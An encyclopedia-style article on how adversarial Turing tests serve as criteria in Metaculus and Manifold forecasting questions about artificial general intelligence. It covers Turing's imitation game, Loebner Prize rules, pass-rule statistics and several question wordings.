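# Adversarial Turing tests as criteria in forecasting questions about artificial general intelligence

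## What a Turing test is and how a forecasting question uses one

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a loose name for an AI system that can do most of the intellectual work people can do. Forecasting platforms collect predictions of when the first such system will arrive. The most relevant here are Metaculus, where users enter forecasts and earn points for accuracy, and Manifold, where they bet play money. Predictions about AGI need an agreed criterion for when it has arrived, and several questions on these sites use a Turing test as part or all of that criterion. In a Turing test, judges converse with hidden parties and try to tell a machine from a human. These questions use demanding versions of the test, some with hours of questioning and some with expert judges.

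### The imitation game

All these versions descend from a guessing game that the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He used it to replace the question of whether machines can think, which he considered too meaningless to discuss. The game is first played by three people. A man (A) and a woman (B) sit apart from a questioner (C), who knows them only as X and Y. C can question either of them and must then say which is the man and which is the woman. A tries to make C answer wrongly, while B tries to help C. Turing thought B would probably do best by telling the truth. The players type their messages, ideally over a teleprinter, so that C can't hear their voices. Turing then replaced A with a machine and asked whether C would be wrong as often as before.

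Commentators have argued over whether the machine must then pass for a woman. Jack Copeland, who edited a collection of Turing's papers, thinks it need not, because later in the same article a man takes the part of B, and in 1952 Turing spoke of a machine pretending to be a man. In the usual modern form, a machine and a human both claim to be human, and C questions them, unseen, and decides which one is. C is called the *judge*, or "interrogator" in research papers. The human taking part alongside the machine is the *confederate*, though some writers say "witness" or "foil".

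The machine may try to deceive the interrogator. In one of Turing's sample exchanges, the player is asked to add 34957 and 70764, waits about thirty seconds and answers 105621, which is 100 too low. Turing does not comment on the error, but it fits his later remark in the paper that a machine built for this game would make deliberate mistakes, since perfect arithmetic would reveal that it was a machine.

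A test is *adversarial* when the judges try to expose the machine. Turing's game is already partly adversarial. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* points out, the machine has to survive questions from someone who knows that one of the two parties is a machine, which is much harder than fooling a person who suspects nothing. It is less clear which questions the judge may ask. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science holds that Turing's test rules out the trick questions computer scientists like to use to catch chatbots, such as puzzles about what a pronoun refers to. That is hard to reconcile with what Turing said in a 1952 radio discussion. According to IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*, when someone asked what the judge might ask, Turing answered "Anything" and added that the questions need not really be questions.

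Some forecasting questions also require the confederates to try to prove that they are human. Player B had that job in Turing's 1950 paper, but a bored volunteer may not make the effort. One remedy is to pay players according to the result. In *Who are you?*, Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) ran a variant in which a player imitates a particular person the judge knows. In rounds with only human players, the judge and the real person each got $5 if the judge chose correctly, and the impersonator got $10 if the judge chose wrongly.

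### One hidden party or two

Turing's 1950 game is a *three-party test*, in which the judge talks to one human and one machine and says which is the human. In a *two-party test*, the judge talks to a single hidden party and says whether it is human or machine. Turing also described this form in the 1950 paper, where he compared the game "with the player B omitted" to an oral examination, which shows whether a candidate understands something or has merely learnt it by rote. *Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said To Think?* (1952), his radio discussion with Max Newman, Richard Braithwaite and Geoffrey Jefferson, describes a two-party test in which each member of a jury questions one hidden party at a time, does so many times, and sometimes faces a real human. Turing worried that jurors who dreaded the embarrassment of being fooled might say "machine" every time without thinking.

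Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, give two reasons why a second hidden party makes the test harder for the machine. First, the judge can compare the machine's answers with a real person's answers to the same questions, rather than with a mental picture of how people talk. Second, the judge knows that exactly one of the two hidden parties is a machine. In a two-party test, a judge who doesn't know the base rate (how common machines are among the hidden parties) may call nearly everyone human, or nearly everyone a machine, and either habit distorts the result without revealing anything about the machine.

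The scores of the two formats therefore mean different things. A three-party test is usually scored by the *win rate*, the share of games in which the judge picks the machine as the human. Judges who guess produce a win rate of 50%, and every win for the machine is a loss for a confederate. In a two-party test, a score of 50% does not mean that the machine matched humans, because judges also mistake real people for machines. Wellyanto and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which a language model convinced judges in 49.7% of its games, while humans convinced them in 66%.

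Judges who pay no attention will also produce a win rate near 50%. To guard against this, Jones and Bergen included ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. They reasoned that if judges could not identify even ELIZA as a machine, their verdicts on other systems would not be evidence.

### The criterion and the forecast

Turing's paper gives both a criterion for success and a forecast, and later claims of success often confuse the two. Under the criterion, a machine does well if judges are wrong as often with it as they are when a man imitates a woman. Turing's forecast was that in about fifty years, computers with a storage capacity of about 10⁹ binary digits (125 megabytes) would play so well that an average judge would have no more than a 70% chance of making the correct identification after five minutes of questioning.

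The criterion requires the machine to mislead the judge at least as often as the man does in the original game. The forecast is that the machine will mislead the judge in at least 30% of games. If men fool the judge in 40 games out of 100 and a machine does so in 35, the machine bears out the forecast but fails the criterion. If the men fooled the judge in only 20, the same machine would meet both. Many researchers use neither standard and look instead for a win rate of 50%, at which judges do no better than chance. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science lists all three ways of scoring as positions that interpreters still hold, so some interpreters do defend reading the 70% figure as the rule.

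The case for treating 30% as a pass mark is weak. In the 1952 discussion, Turing said it would be at least 100 years before a machine stood any chance with no questions barred. He could have changed his mind in two years, but it is simpler to suppose that he never considered fooling judges 30% of the time a pass. Wellyanto and colleagues also treat the five minutes and the 70% as part of a separate prediction. A 30% threshold would also be too easy to meet. In 2014 some people announced that Eugene Goostman, a chatbot presented as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, had passed the Turing test because it had fooled 33% of the judges at a contest. By that standard, a program called PC Therapist had already passed in 1991, when it fooled half of its judges, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

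### What Turing left open

The encyclopedia itself treats the required percentage, the length of the conversation and the number of exchanges as adjustable. Anyone who holds a Turing test, or makes one the condition of a forecast, has to choose a value for each.

The test's length is the most obvious of these choices. Jones and Bergen treat five minutes as the duration Turing suggested, and experimenters have made it a convention. But according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Turing set no duration and did not rule out letting judges continue until they felt sure.

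Turing's 1950 paper also gives few details about the judges. His forecast concerns an "average" judge, but he does not specify whether judges should be lay people or experts, what they should know about the other players, or what they stand to gain from a correct verdict. A *lay judge*, one whom the organisers did not select for expertise in AI or in detecting it, may miss signs that a specialist would look for at once.

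Turing wanted the test to use typed text, which separates intellectual capacities from physical ones, so that judges would not mark a machine down for its looks or voice. No machine could produce a convincing voice when he wrote, and later designers have felt free to add sound and pictures.

He gave no number of trials either, and small contests can mislead. A machine with a 20% chance of fooling any given judge has about a 32% chance of fooling three or more of ten independent judges, and so appearing to reach the 30% mark. With a hundred judges, its chance of fooling thirty or more is about 1%. The 2014 contest was between these sizes. BBVA OpenMind's account of it and a similar 2012 event mentions thirty judges, thirty hidden humans and five machines. On a panel of thirty, 33% is ten people, and one judge changing their mind moves the result by more than three percentage points.

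The *pass rule* is the share of judges a machine must fool, or the ranking it must reach among the contestants, for a contest or question to count it as having passed. The closest Turing came to giving one in 1952 was to say that a "considerable proportion" of the jury must be taken in. A contest organiser can decide on the day what counts as considerable, but someone writing a forecasting question must decide years ahead and must also specify who may run the test, which Turing had no reason to discuss.

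### How a platform question works

The author of a question on a forecasting platform describes the event and writes the *resolution criteria*, the conditions under which the question is to be settled. If the question is whether something will happen by a certain date, each user gives a probability. If the question is when it will happen, each user spreads probability over a range of dates, which on Metaculus is done by moving sliders. Users can revise their forecasts at will, and the site combines them into a community forecast. On Manifold, users buy and sell shares in an answer, and the price serves as the probability. A person or organization must eventually declare what happened, and the platform then awards points or play money accordingly.

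An early version of the Metaculus question *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised* required a single unified system to meet four criteria, one of which was a Turing test. Either a direct demonstration or a confident and credible statement by the developers that their system could meet the criteria would settle the question, so it could in principle close without anyone holding a Turing test. If people disagreed about a system, the question's author and two AI experts chosen by the author would decide by majority vote. The question would resolve to the date when a talk, paper or press release first described the system and its capabilities to the public, even if the vote came much later.

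Forecasters on such a question have to predict both what AI systems will be able to do and what evidence the people who settle the question will accept. When the criterion is a test that somebody must organise, a system can be capable of passing years before that evidence exists.

### Why a Turing test

That Metaculus question's author admitted that AGI is difficult to define precisely and offered concrete tests instead. Most tests of AI systems are benchmarks, fixed sets of problems with known answers. They are inexpensive to run and easy to score, but a high score may come from memorised answers or from shortcuts that happen to work on those problems. Jones and Bergen contrast this with the Turing test, in which many different judges can raise any topic and press on any weakness they find. Turing illustrates this with an examination on a sonnet. The examiner asks why the poet wrote of a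 summer's day and not a spring day, and the candidate replies that "spring" would not scan. The examiner points out that a winter's day would scan, and the candidate answers that nobody wants to be compared to one. The examiner then asks about Christmas and Mr Pickwick, a question no one could have written before hearing that answer. This openness is a large attraction for a question about *general* intelligence, since its author need not guess years in advance which abilities machines will lack.

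Jones and Bergen suggest that the Turing test measures how humanlike a machine seems rather than how intelligent it is, and their judges spent more effort on small talk and personality than on knowledge or reasoning. Failing the test also doesn't show a lack of intelligence. Turing himself raised the objection that a machine might think in a way very different from ours and give itself away. He called this objection very strong, but answered that it need not trouble us if some machine does play the game well. That answer suits his purpose of showing that machines could think, but it is less useful to a forecaster. A system that met every other criterion for AGI could fail this one because it honestly answered the question "Are you a machine?", or because its developers saw no profit in training it to deceive. The forecasting question would then stay open.

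## The Loebner silver prize standard in Metaculus's weak AGI question

Metaculus later retitled the AGI question described above, which now concerns the first "weakly general AI system" and is known as the *weak AGI question*. Its one-line Turing clause refers to the Loebner Prize, a contest for chatbots. The system must "reliably" pass a test "of the type that would win" that contest's silver medal. The system must also score at least 90% on a robust set of Winograd schemas (puzzles about what a pronoun refers to). It must reach the 75th percentile of human students on the mathematics section of the SAT, a US college admission exam, after training on fewer than ten SAT exams. Finally, it must learn to explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* in under 100 hours of play.

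The other three requirements set numerical thresholds, but the Turing test requirement borrows the rules of an outside contest, so whoever resolves the question has to know what those rules were. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)*, a 2023 post on the discussion forum LessWrong, rates this requirement the hardest of the four because it is the only one in which an opponent looks for the system's weak points.

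### How the final worked

Hugh Loebner, an American businessman, sponsored the contest, which began in 1991. In a typical year, the program that the judges found most humanlike earned a bronze medal and a few thousand dollars, even if it had fooled nobody. The silver medal, worth $25,000, was for a program that passed the test in text. The gold medal came with $100,000, and the International Herald Tribune (2001) reported that a winning program would also have to sound and look like a person. No program ever won silver or gold.

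*Loebner Prize 2006 $2000 and a Bronze Medal* (Loebner, 2005) set out the rules for the 2006 final, which was to have four programs, four human confederates and four judges. In each round, each judge would type to one program and one confederate for 27 minutes. The pairings ensured that every judge met all the programs and all the confederates, and that no program faced the same confederate twice. After the last round, the judges would have 20 minutes to reread their transcripts and would then divide 100 points within each pair according to how human the two parties seemed. Loebner allowed no ties, so one party had to get at least 51. A program's score was the number of judges who preferred it to the confederate, and a score of two out of four would win the silver medal. Loebner chose this threshold because it meant that two different judges had independently found the program more human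 than two different people.

The LessWrong post describes the 2018 final in nearly the same terms: four judges, four programs, four humans, four rounds of 25 minutes, and silver for fooling half the judges. Under the 2011 rules, which the linguist Dennis Baron quoted at length, rounds also lasted 25 minutes, and silver went to any entry that "fools two or more judges comparing two or more humans". With four judges, that is the same threshold. All these finals were three-party tests.

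Each judge had at most 25 minutes with a given program, and split that time between two simultaneous conversations. The 100 minutes of questioning mentioned by the LessWrong writer is the total for all four judges. The judges rarely needed the full 25 minutes. Rory Cellan-Jones, a BBC journalist who judged in 2015, asked both parties in one round whether they liked a television baking show. One said it did, and the other, after persistent questioning, replied "I sometimes question what it is to be a human". According to the live report by Wakefield (2015), Cellan-Jones found it hard work to keep a conversation going for 25 minutes once he had realised he was talking to a robot.

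Programs reached the final through a separate selection stage, which is not part of the silver standard. *AISB Loebner Prize 2018 Finalist Selection Transcripts* (Martin, 2018) records eleven entries answering the same 20 questions, each worth up to two points. Tutor came first with 27 points. Mitsuku, which went on to win the bronze medal, came second with 25. It answered a question about the third angle of a triangle with "Earth is the third planet". A perfect score at this stage would be weak evidence of how a program would do in the final, where judges could follow up on any odd reply.

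In the 2011 final, none of the four programs fooled any of the four judges, according to the University of Exeter's *Loebner Prize* (2011). A junior panel of four schoolboys also identified the machine every time, with only ten minutes for each human-machine pair. Eugene Goostman, the chatbot whose supporters would claim three years later that it had passed the Turing test, didn't reach that final. It came eighth of nine when an audience voted on the entrants' answers.

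### What changed from year to year

The final had four judges only in some periods. ZDNet's *Bots fail to live up to Turing Test* describes an earlier contest in Guildford at which nine judges spent five minutes with each of twelve hidden parties, ten of them machines. The 2008 final also used five-minute rounds, but paired each program with a human. Shah (2009), who helped to organise that contest, explained that she and her colleague Kevin Warwick did not think the programs were ready for Loebner's twenty minutes or more, and that Turing had written of five. The longer rounds returned in 2010. IOL's *UK university holds AI test*, a newspaper report on the 2008 contest, states that silver required a longer version of the test as well as fooling at least half the judges, which suggests that no result in the five-minute rounds could have won the medal.

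The judges varied, as did the timing. For the first contest, in 1991, the organisers picked judges and confederates without much expertise in computers, according to The Computer Museum, and restricted each conversation to a topic such as Shakespeare's plays or Burgundy wines. Four of the six programs fooled at least one judge, and two judges took the same human for a computer. Stuart Shieber, who served as a referee at the event, criticises the limits on topic and tone in *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test*. The prize committee had added these limits to give the machines a chance.

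By 2011 conversation was unrestricted and the panel was more expert, with a professor of artificial intelligence and robotics, a specialist in how computers represent knowledge, and two writers from popular science magazines. The 2014 panel had two computer scientists, a psychology lecturer and the television presenter James May. The LessWrong post calls the judges experts, which fits about half of them. Robby Garner, whose program won the bronze medal in 1998 and 1999, complained in a forum discussion of the 2019 contest that experts and journalists had spoiled the recent finals and that Turing had meant ordinary people to judge.

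Accounts of the pass rule also conflict. One of the 2014 judges wrote in Canterbury Christ Church University's *Who's there?* that a program needed to convince three of the four judges to win silver. The following year, Wakefield reported that convincing half the judges would win the $100,000 prize. Both were probably mistaken. The written rules for 2006 and 2011 set the silver threshold at two judges, as does the 2018 account, and the $100,000 prize was for the gold medal, which required a test with sound and pictures.

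Even the two correct versions, "two judges" and "half the judges", mean the same thing only with a panel of four. In the 2008 final, a program called Elbot fooled three of the twelve judges, which is more than two but well short of half, and it won the bronze.

### What "reliably" adds

Suppose a program imitates people so well that the judges can only guess. Each of the four judges then picks it as the human with probability 1/2, so there are 2⁴ = 16 equally likely combinations of verdicts. In one of these no judge picks the program, and in four exactly one judge does. In the other eleven, at least two judges pick the program and it wins the silver medal, so its chance is 11/16, or about 69%. The LessWrong writer noticed that a perfect program would sometimes lose by bad luck and did not know how the organisers allowed for it. If the medal had really required three judges, the chance would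 have been only 5/16, or about 31%.

A single contest is also generous to poor programs. If *p* is the program's win rate and the judges decide independently, its chance of fooling at least two of the four is

1 − (1 − *p*)⁴ − 4*p*(1 − *p*)³.

The middle column below gives this chance for several win rates. The right-hand column gives the chance of reaching the silver standard in at least six of ten contests. That threshold is arbitrary, but it shows the effect of repeating the contest.

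| Win rate | Silver in one contest | Silver in at least six of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 18% | 0.4% |
| 30% | 35% | 9% |
| 50% | 69% | 83% |
| 75% | 95% | over 99.9% |

A program that judges correctly identify 70% of the time still has about a one in three chance of winning a medal, roughly half the chance of a program they can't detect at all. One success is therefore weak evidence of which kind of program won. The two are much easier to tell apart over ten contests. "Reliably" only makes sense if it requires repeated success, but Metaculus doesn't specify how many contests there must be or what share of them the system must pass.

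If "reliable" is read strictly, as a 95% chance of passing any given contest, a system needs a win rate of about 75%, as the last row shows. Judges would have to find it more human than actual humans three times out of four. Metaculus is very unlikely to have meant that, since it describes all four requirements as easy for a typical college-educated person. If a second person took the program's place and the two people seemed equally human, that person would reach the silver standard only 69% of the time.

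A more sensible reading requires the system to do about as well as a person would, with a win rate near 50% over many judges. Measuring that takes a large trial. Even with 100 judges, equivalent to 25 Loebner finals, the observed rate could be about ten percentage points too high or too low by chance. The strict reading and this one can lead to opposite results for the same system, and the clause does not specify which applies.

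### A standard without a contest

Loebner died in 2016. By then the AISB, a British society for AI research, had taken over the contest and moved it to Bletchley Park, the wartime codebreaking centre where Turing had worked. The society held the last traditional final there in 2018. The next year's organiser wrote in *Loebner Prize 2019 (unofficial announcement from organiser)* (2019) that the old format was unsustainable. Bletchley Park gave the event too little public exposure to attract sponsors, and entrants had complained about the rules. He dropped the competitive rounds. Anyone who still wanted a classic test could get help finding confederates, but the winner would receive no medal or money.

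A public exhibition of 17 chatbots replaced the final in September 2019. Swansea University's *Mitsuku wins 2019 Loebner Prize and Best Overall Chatbot at AISB X* (2019) describes it as part of a larger event with art and workshops for schoolchildren. Visitors, rather than a selected panel, talked to the chatbots, and no humans competed against the programs, as Neowin's *A tangible Turing test* had reported in advance. Without human confederates for judges to compare with the programs, the silver prize rule no longer applied. BBC News' *Robot Bores* called the contest defunct in November 2020. As of August 2026, the latest Loebner news on the society's website was the AISB's report on the Swansea event (2019).

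Metaculus opened a question about the medal itself, *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal* (2021), number 8025, on 24 September 2021, ten months after the BBC's article. The median of five people's forecasts was July 2031. On 27 October Metaculus resolved the question as ambiguous, presumably because nobody was left to award the medal.

Metaculus question 73, *Will the "silver" Turing Test be passed by 2026?*, is much more popular and does not explicitly depend on the medal. It drew 791 forecasters, who put the probability at 60%. In December 2024, it was closed and awaiting resolution. "Silver" presumably comes from Loebner's medal. On another Metaculus question, forecasters estimate how many years will separate the silver test from the first AGI system, so some still treat "silver" as a milestone even though the contest has ended.

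Unlike question 8025, the weak AGI question doesn't require the contest to be revived, because the system need only pass a test *of the type* that would win the prize. If there is a dispute over which tests qualify, the question's author and the two AI experts decide. They could reasonably use the 2018 final as their model: one human and one machine in each pair, 25 minutes of open conversation, at least some judges who know the subject, and half the judges fooled. This was the contest's last traditional format, and it closely matches the rules Loebner wrote himself. The five-minute rounds of 2008 could serve as an easier standard, although silver reportedly required a longer test.

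It would make no sense to keep some of the old rules, because the clause would then exclude programs for the hardware they need. Loebner asked for entries on a CD, a DVD or a USB stick, and the University of Exeter tested the 2011 programs on a PC with 6 gigabytes of memory. Many large language models run only in data centres and could not have entered on those terms.

The same system must also do well at SAT mathematics, which creates a less obvious difficulty, since its knowledge could give it away in the Turing test. Steve Worswick, who built Mitsuku, observed that a program that gives the exact population of Norway seems less human than one that has no idea. The LessWrong writer expected developers to solve this fairly easily, by further training or just by instructing the model to hide what it knows. Metaculus requires a single integrated system that can, for example, explain its reasoning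 on an exam question, and rules out a collection of specialised parts. A model that feigns ignorance when instructed to, and takes the exam without those instructions, should qualify. The experts would have good grounds to reject a system in which one model was trained to chat and another to do mathematics.

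## The two-hour multimedia test in Metaculus's general AI question

Metaculus has a second and harder AGI question, number 5121 (the *general AI question*), which asks when someone will devise, test and announce the first "general AI system". The question contains its own description of the Turing test instead of borrowing a contest's rules, so the end of the Loebner Prize did not affect it. The same system must also assemble a scale-model Ferrari, answer questions in many fields of expertise and solve programming problems. About 1,800 people had made forecasts by March 2026, the date of the copy in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question*.

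### What the clause requires

The system must "reliably pass a 2-hour, adversarial Turing test". Two hours is 24 times as long as the five minutes in Turing's forecast. A judge with that much time can return to something a party said an hour earlier, or teach both parties an invented card game and watch them play. It is unclear from the clause whether a judge gets two hours with each party or two hours in all. A judge who divided two hours equally among five hidden parties would have 24 minutes for each, about the length of one round in a Loebner final.

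Judges and hidden parties can exchange text, pictures and sound recordings, as people do in an everyday messaging app. They don't have to talk live, and the clause does not mention video. Because the clause uses the word "can", the test would still seem to comply if everyone had these options but only typed for the whole two hours.

Judges must ask "interesting and difficult questions, designed to advantage human participants", and try to unmask the computer. Many difficult questions favor the computer instead. For example, a language model may well know the boiling point of an obscure solvent, which few people know. Knowing where current systems fail helps judges find questions that people handle better, but Metaculus does not require that knowledge. Manifold's *Will the first AI to pass a 2-hour adversarial Turing test* copies the clause almost word for word but adds that the judges are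 AI experts "who understand AI weaknesses". Metaculus's instructions also apply only to judges, so the confederates are not obliged to try to prove that they are human.

A single demonstration is enough, and the test need only be "sufficiently similar" to the one described. Some allowance is sensible, because nobody has committed to running this exact test. Without it, the question would stay open if a machine passed a test that left out audio files or stopped after 110 minutes. But the clause sets no limit on how far a test may depart from the description. A natural principle would be to accept changes that make the test no easier for the machine, or only trivially easier. A three-hour test would then count, but a five-minute typed one would not. Forecasters can only guess whether Metaculus would apply that principle.

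Metaculus's administrators must also judge the test to be well designed. *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) reports an experiment that put the same models through a simple and an enhanced version of the test, and argues that only a well-designed test demands human-level intelligence across diverse tasks. The paper also suggests letting both humans and machines use the internet and work with other AIs. The Metaculus clause has no rule about either, though the choice could affect the verdicts, because a confederate who asked a chatbot for help with hard questions might begin to sound like a chatbot.

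The question may resolve without anyone holding the test. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a play-money copy of the question, accepts a credible statement by the developers, as the weak AGI question does. It also lets a committee of the author and two AI experts settle the question by vote even when there is no dispute, whereas the committee in the weak AGI question only rules on disputes. Metaculus has since relaxed the requirement on expert knowledge, so it may have changed these rules too.

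### What it leaves out

The clause does not specify the number of judges or confederates, or whether each judge questions one hidden party at a time or a machine and a human together. It also has no pass rule, though Metaculus included one in a later question, *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022).

Suppose ten judges each question one machine and one confederate for two hours, and four of them pick the machine as the human. Whether the machine has passed depends on the test's rule for passing.

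| Pass rule | Votes needed from ten judges | Result with four votes |
|---|---|---|
| Judges do not do significantly better than guessing (5% level) | 2 | Pass |
| At least 30% of judges pick the machine | 3 | Pass |
| At least half of the judges pick the machine | 5 | Fail |

The half-the-judges rule is Loebner's silver standard. The 30% rule is harder to justify, but Walsh (2022), in *The Meta-Turing Test*, notes that many people have read it into Turing's paper. The statistical rule is defensible because ten judges who guessed would get six or more verdicts right 38% of the time, so six correct verdicts are poor evidence that these judges could tell the parties apart. But the rule is easiest to satisfy with a small panel. If 40 judges out of 100 picked the machine, its win rate would still be 40%, but guessers would get 60 or more verdicts right only about 3% of the time, so the machine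 would fail.

An administrator could defend either the statistical rule or the half-the-judges rule as the meaning of "pass". Organisers could reduce the uncertainty by announcing their rule in advance and asking Metaculus whether it would accept the result.

### One demonstration of reliability

"Reliably" suggests repeated success, but a single demonstration also satisfies the clause. Read literally, this would allow one two-hour test with one judge and one confederate to resolve the question. A machine that people could not distinguish from a human would fail such a test half the time, and a much worse machine would sometimes pass.

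Developers can also try more than once. As calculated above for the Loebner final, a machine with a win rate of only 20% has an 18% chance of fooling at least two of four judges. If its developers held five such tests, the chance of at least one success would be 63%. They could then publicise only the success as their single demonstration.

The two provisions fit together better if one demonstration can contain many conversations. A trial with 100 judges is a single event, but it gives a fair estimate of how often the machine succeeds. On this reading, the administrators would reject a trial with one judge as badly designed, and "reliably" would still be a real requirement. With two-hour conversations and a confederate in every game, a trial with 100 judges would take 400 hours of people's time, compared with about 17 hours if the conversations lasted five minutes.

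One argument against requiring the machine to win very often in the weak AGI question was that a typical college-educated person is supposed to be able to meet the standard. That argument has less force in the general AI question, because Metaculus says only that "at least some humans" can meet the criteria. An unusually convincing person might persuade judges three times out of four. Still, it would be odd to fail a machine for seeming only as human as the average confederate.

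### What images and audio add

A judge who can send files as well as typed text can ask about sights and sounds without having to describe them. The judge might send a photograph of a kitchen after a party and ask what probably happened there, or a recording of two people talking over each other and ask which one is annoyed. Researchers have proposed separate tests of this kind of understanding. *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) describes the Visual Turing Test, which consists of yes-or-no questions about an image, and the Marcus Test, which covers the plot, humour and sarcasm in a video.

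In a messaging conversation, the judge can also ask for a file in return. Suppose the judge invents a word and asks each party to write it on paper, put the paper beside one of their shoes and photograph it from two sides. A confederate with a phone could do this in two minutes. A machine would have to generate two pictures in which the shoe, the handwriting and the light match. If the judge asks for a voice message, the machine would have to produce a voice that suits the age and origin it has claimed, and use the same voice when the judge asks for another recording an hour later. The machine could decline, but that would look suspicious if the confederate had just complied.

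These probes make the test harder, but partly by rewarding skill at forgery. A system could reason as well as any person and still fail because it drew a shoelace badly. Turing's test avoided this problem by using only typed text. Organisers could ban requests for photographs of the participants' surroundings, and they would have good reason to ban at least pictures of faces, since a judge might recognise a confederate. But each ban removes a way of exposing the machine, and the clause does not specify which bans a well-designed test may include.

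It is also somewhat unclear which systems could enter. The system must be unified, as in the weak AGI question, but a language model might write its own messages and use separate programs for pictures and speech. If it planned the pictures and could discuss them afterwards, it would probably satisfy the intention behind this rule.

### An examination instead of an imitation

An older Metaculus question, *Will there be Human-machine intelligence parity before 2040?* (Anthony, 2016), is about a two-hour examination in which a machine competes with graduate students. Metaculus called this "a particular adversarial test" in the early text of the weak AGI question. It is adversarial only in that the examiners choose questions that favour the humans, and nobody has to work out which candidate is the machine.

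The rules, as quoted in Manifold's *Human-machine intelligence parity achieved before 2030*, require three expert interviewers and three human candidates. The candidates are graduate students from top-25 research universities, one each in physics, mathematics and computer science, and must be chosen independently of the interviewers. The students and the machine all answer an identical series of questions, which the interviewers may put in text, images, speech or some other form. A disinterested third party marks the answers without knowing whose they are.

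A machine could do very well in the parity exam and still be easy to identify as a machine. If it answered every physics question perfectly in ten seconds, it would get full marks, but a judge in a Turing test would have identified it by the second answer. A machine could also persuade most judges that it was human by chatting like an ordinary person and making plausible excuses for not knowing any physics, but it would get hardly any marks in the exam. Walsh objects to the Turing test because it rewards deception. The parity exam avoids this, since a candidate gains nothing by hiding what it knows.

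Unlike a Turing test judge, an examiner who must give every candidate the same questions cannot follow up on one candidate's strange answer. The Manifold version, however, lets examiners invent new questions during the session.

All the candidates may use the internet but may not consult other people, and the rules assume that the machine under test isn't available online. This has become harder to arrange since search engines began showing AI-written answers above some results. The Manifold market's rules add that candidates may not consult other AI systems and that the organiser should try to remove the AI-written answers from search results, so that the students don't get their answers from another machine.

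Other forecasters have treated the parity question as a measure of general AI progress. Manifold's *Will AI progress surprise Metaculus?* defines a jump as surprising if the odds on the parity question triple within two months, for instance if the probability rises from 50% to 75%. Such a jump would not necessarily mean that machines had become harder to tell from people.

### The tournament's version

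In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). Over four months, 89 experts and 80 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions in earlier tournaments) made forecasts about threats to humanity and tried to persuade one another. One question asked when a "unified AI system" would first meet four criteria. According to Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, one was that the system be "Able to reliably pass a 2-hour adversarial Turing test".

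The one-line version keeps the length, the adversarial judging and the word "reliably" from the general AI question, but it leaves out images, audio and the single demonstration. The institute gave further details separately. The tournament's criteria on expert knowledge and programming also resemble those in the general AI question, but *Montezuma's Revenge*, from the weak AGI question, replaced robotics. Hadshar therefore ranks the tournament's criteria as harder than the weak AGI question's and easier than the general AI question's. The superforecasters nevertheless gave a median date of 2060, at a time when Metaculus's forecasters had a median of 2040 for the harder question, so the criteria alone cannot explain the gap.

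One team considered the Turing test separately in its written rationale. Hadshar records in a footnote that the team argued a system might meet this requirement within a decade if language models kept improving as they had from GPT-2 to GPT-3, and as rumours about GPT-4 suggested.

Hadshar quotes the definition of another adversarial Turing test, which the forecasting group Samotsvety used in its AGI forecasts. The machine's opponent is a "top-5%" human who can consult experts on various topics. This specifies the quality of the confederate, one of the things the Metaculus clause leaves open, and makes the test much harder for a machine that knows only as much as an average person. Samotsvety dates AGI from when someone develops a system *capable* of passing, so its forecast does not depend on anyone organising the test.

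## The "long, informed, adversarial" Turing test on Metaculus

Samotsvety based its definition on a Metaculus question, and the definition's wording closely matches question 11861, *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* Matthew Barnett, a forecaster and AI researcher, opened that question on 19 July 2022. He had already written the general AI question and *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (Barnett, 2020), which is about the Kurzweil–Kapor bet. That bet also uses two-hour interviews.

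When a list of AGI definitions included the criteria from the general AI question, Barnett replied that they were out of date. He considered his new definition clearer and more thorough. It is clearer about the Turing test, because it defines each word in the title and gives a pass rule. It also drops the exam questions, the programming problems and the model Ferrari, so the judges have to discover any missing abilities themselves, and an AI that cannot control a robot could still pass. Metaculus, as quoted in Manifold's *AGI When?*, explains that such a test should be extremely difficult for an AI that lacks wide knowledge, common sense, skill at deception or the ability to reason as well as people do.

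About 175 people have made forecasts on the question, a tenth of the number on the general AI question.

### The defined words

Barnett defines a Turing test as any trial in which an AI is instructed to pretend to be human and judges try to tell it apart from human confederates. The trial may take any format and use any media, as long as the participants can communicate in ordinary language. Typed conversations, video calls and group chats all qualify. Telling the AI to play a particular character is allowed.

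The test is "long" if the AI communicates with judges for at least two consecutive hours, so short sessions from different days can't be added together. The two hours apply to the AI, not to each judge, so an AI that talked to 24 judges in a row for five minutes each would meet the definition as written. Barnett almost certainly didn't intend that, and the administrators could reject such a trial as badly designed. The definition sets no minimum time for the confederates. Jones and Bergen's earlier paper, *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), suggests that longer tests might be more exacting, but that depends on each judge having time to follow up on answers.

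In an "informed" test, every judge and every confederate has an expert-level understanding of current AI and how it fails. An expert judge can use this knowledge to choose questions, for instance by asking for an obscene joke that AI developers train their models not to tell. *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test*, Shieber's account of the 1991 Loebner contest, suggests why the confederates might need to be experts too. Cynthia Clay, the confederate whom two judges (three, by Shieber's count) took for a computer, answered questions about Shakespeare so well that one judge decided no human could know so much. A confederate who understood the strengths and weaknesses of machines could have recited fewer facts and done more of what machines do badly.

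"Adversarial" means that judges must make a good-faith attempt to unmask the AI and confederates must make a good-faith attempt to show that they are human. Metaculus adds that judges and confederates all fail together if the AI passes. A confederate therefore can't imitate a chatbot for fun, which the general AI question did not forbid. However, the question does not require organisers to pay participants for success, and an organiser who doesn't would need some other way to show that the participants had tried.

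It is also unclear how far judges and confederates may cooperate. Agreeing on a password beforehand would ensure the AI's defeat, but it would surely be cheating. Suppose instead that the judge asks who fell asleep during a talk at last month's AI conference, and the confederate was there and remembers. The question is fair in one sense, since people do share experiences, but it reveals only that the AI was not in the room. Experts in a small field are likely to share such experiences, and the definition does not say whether judges may use them.

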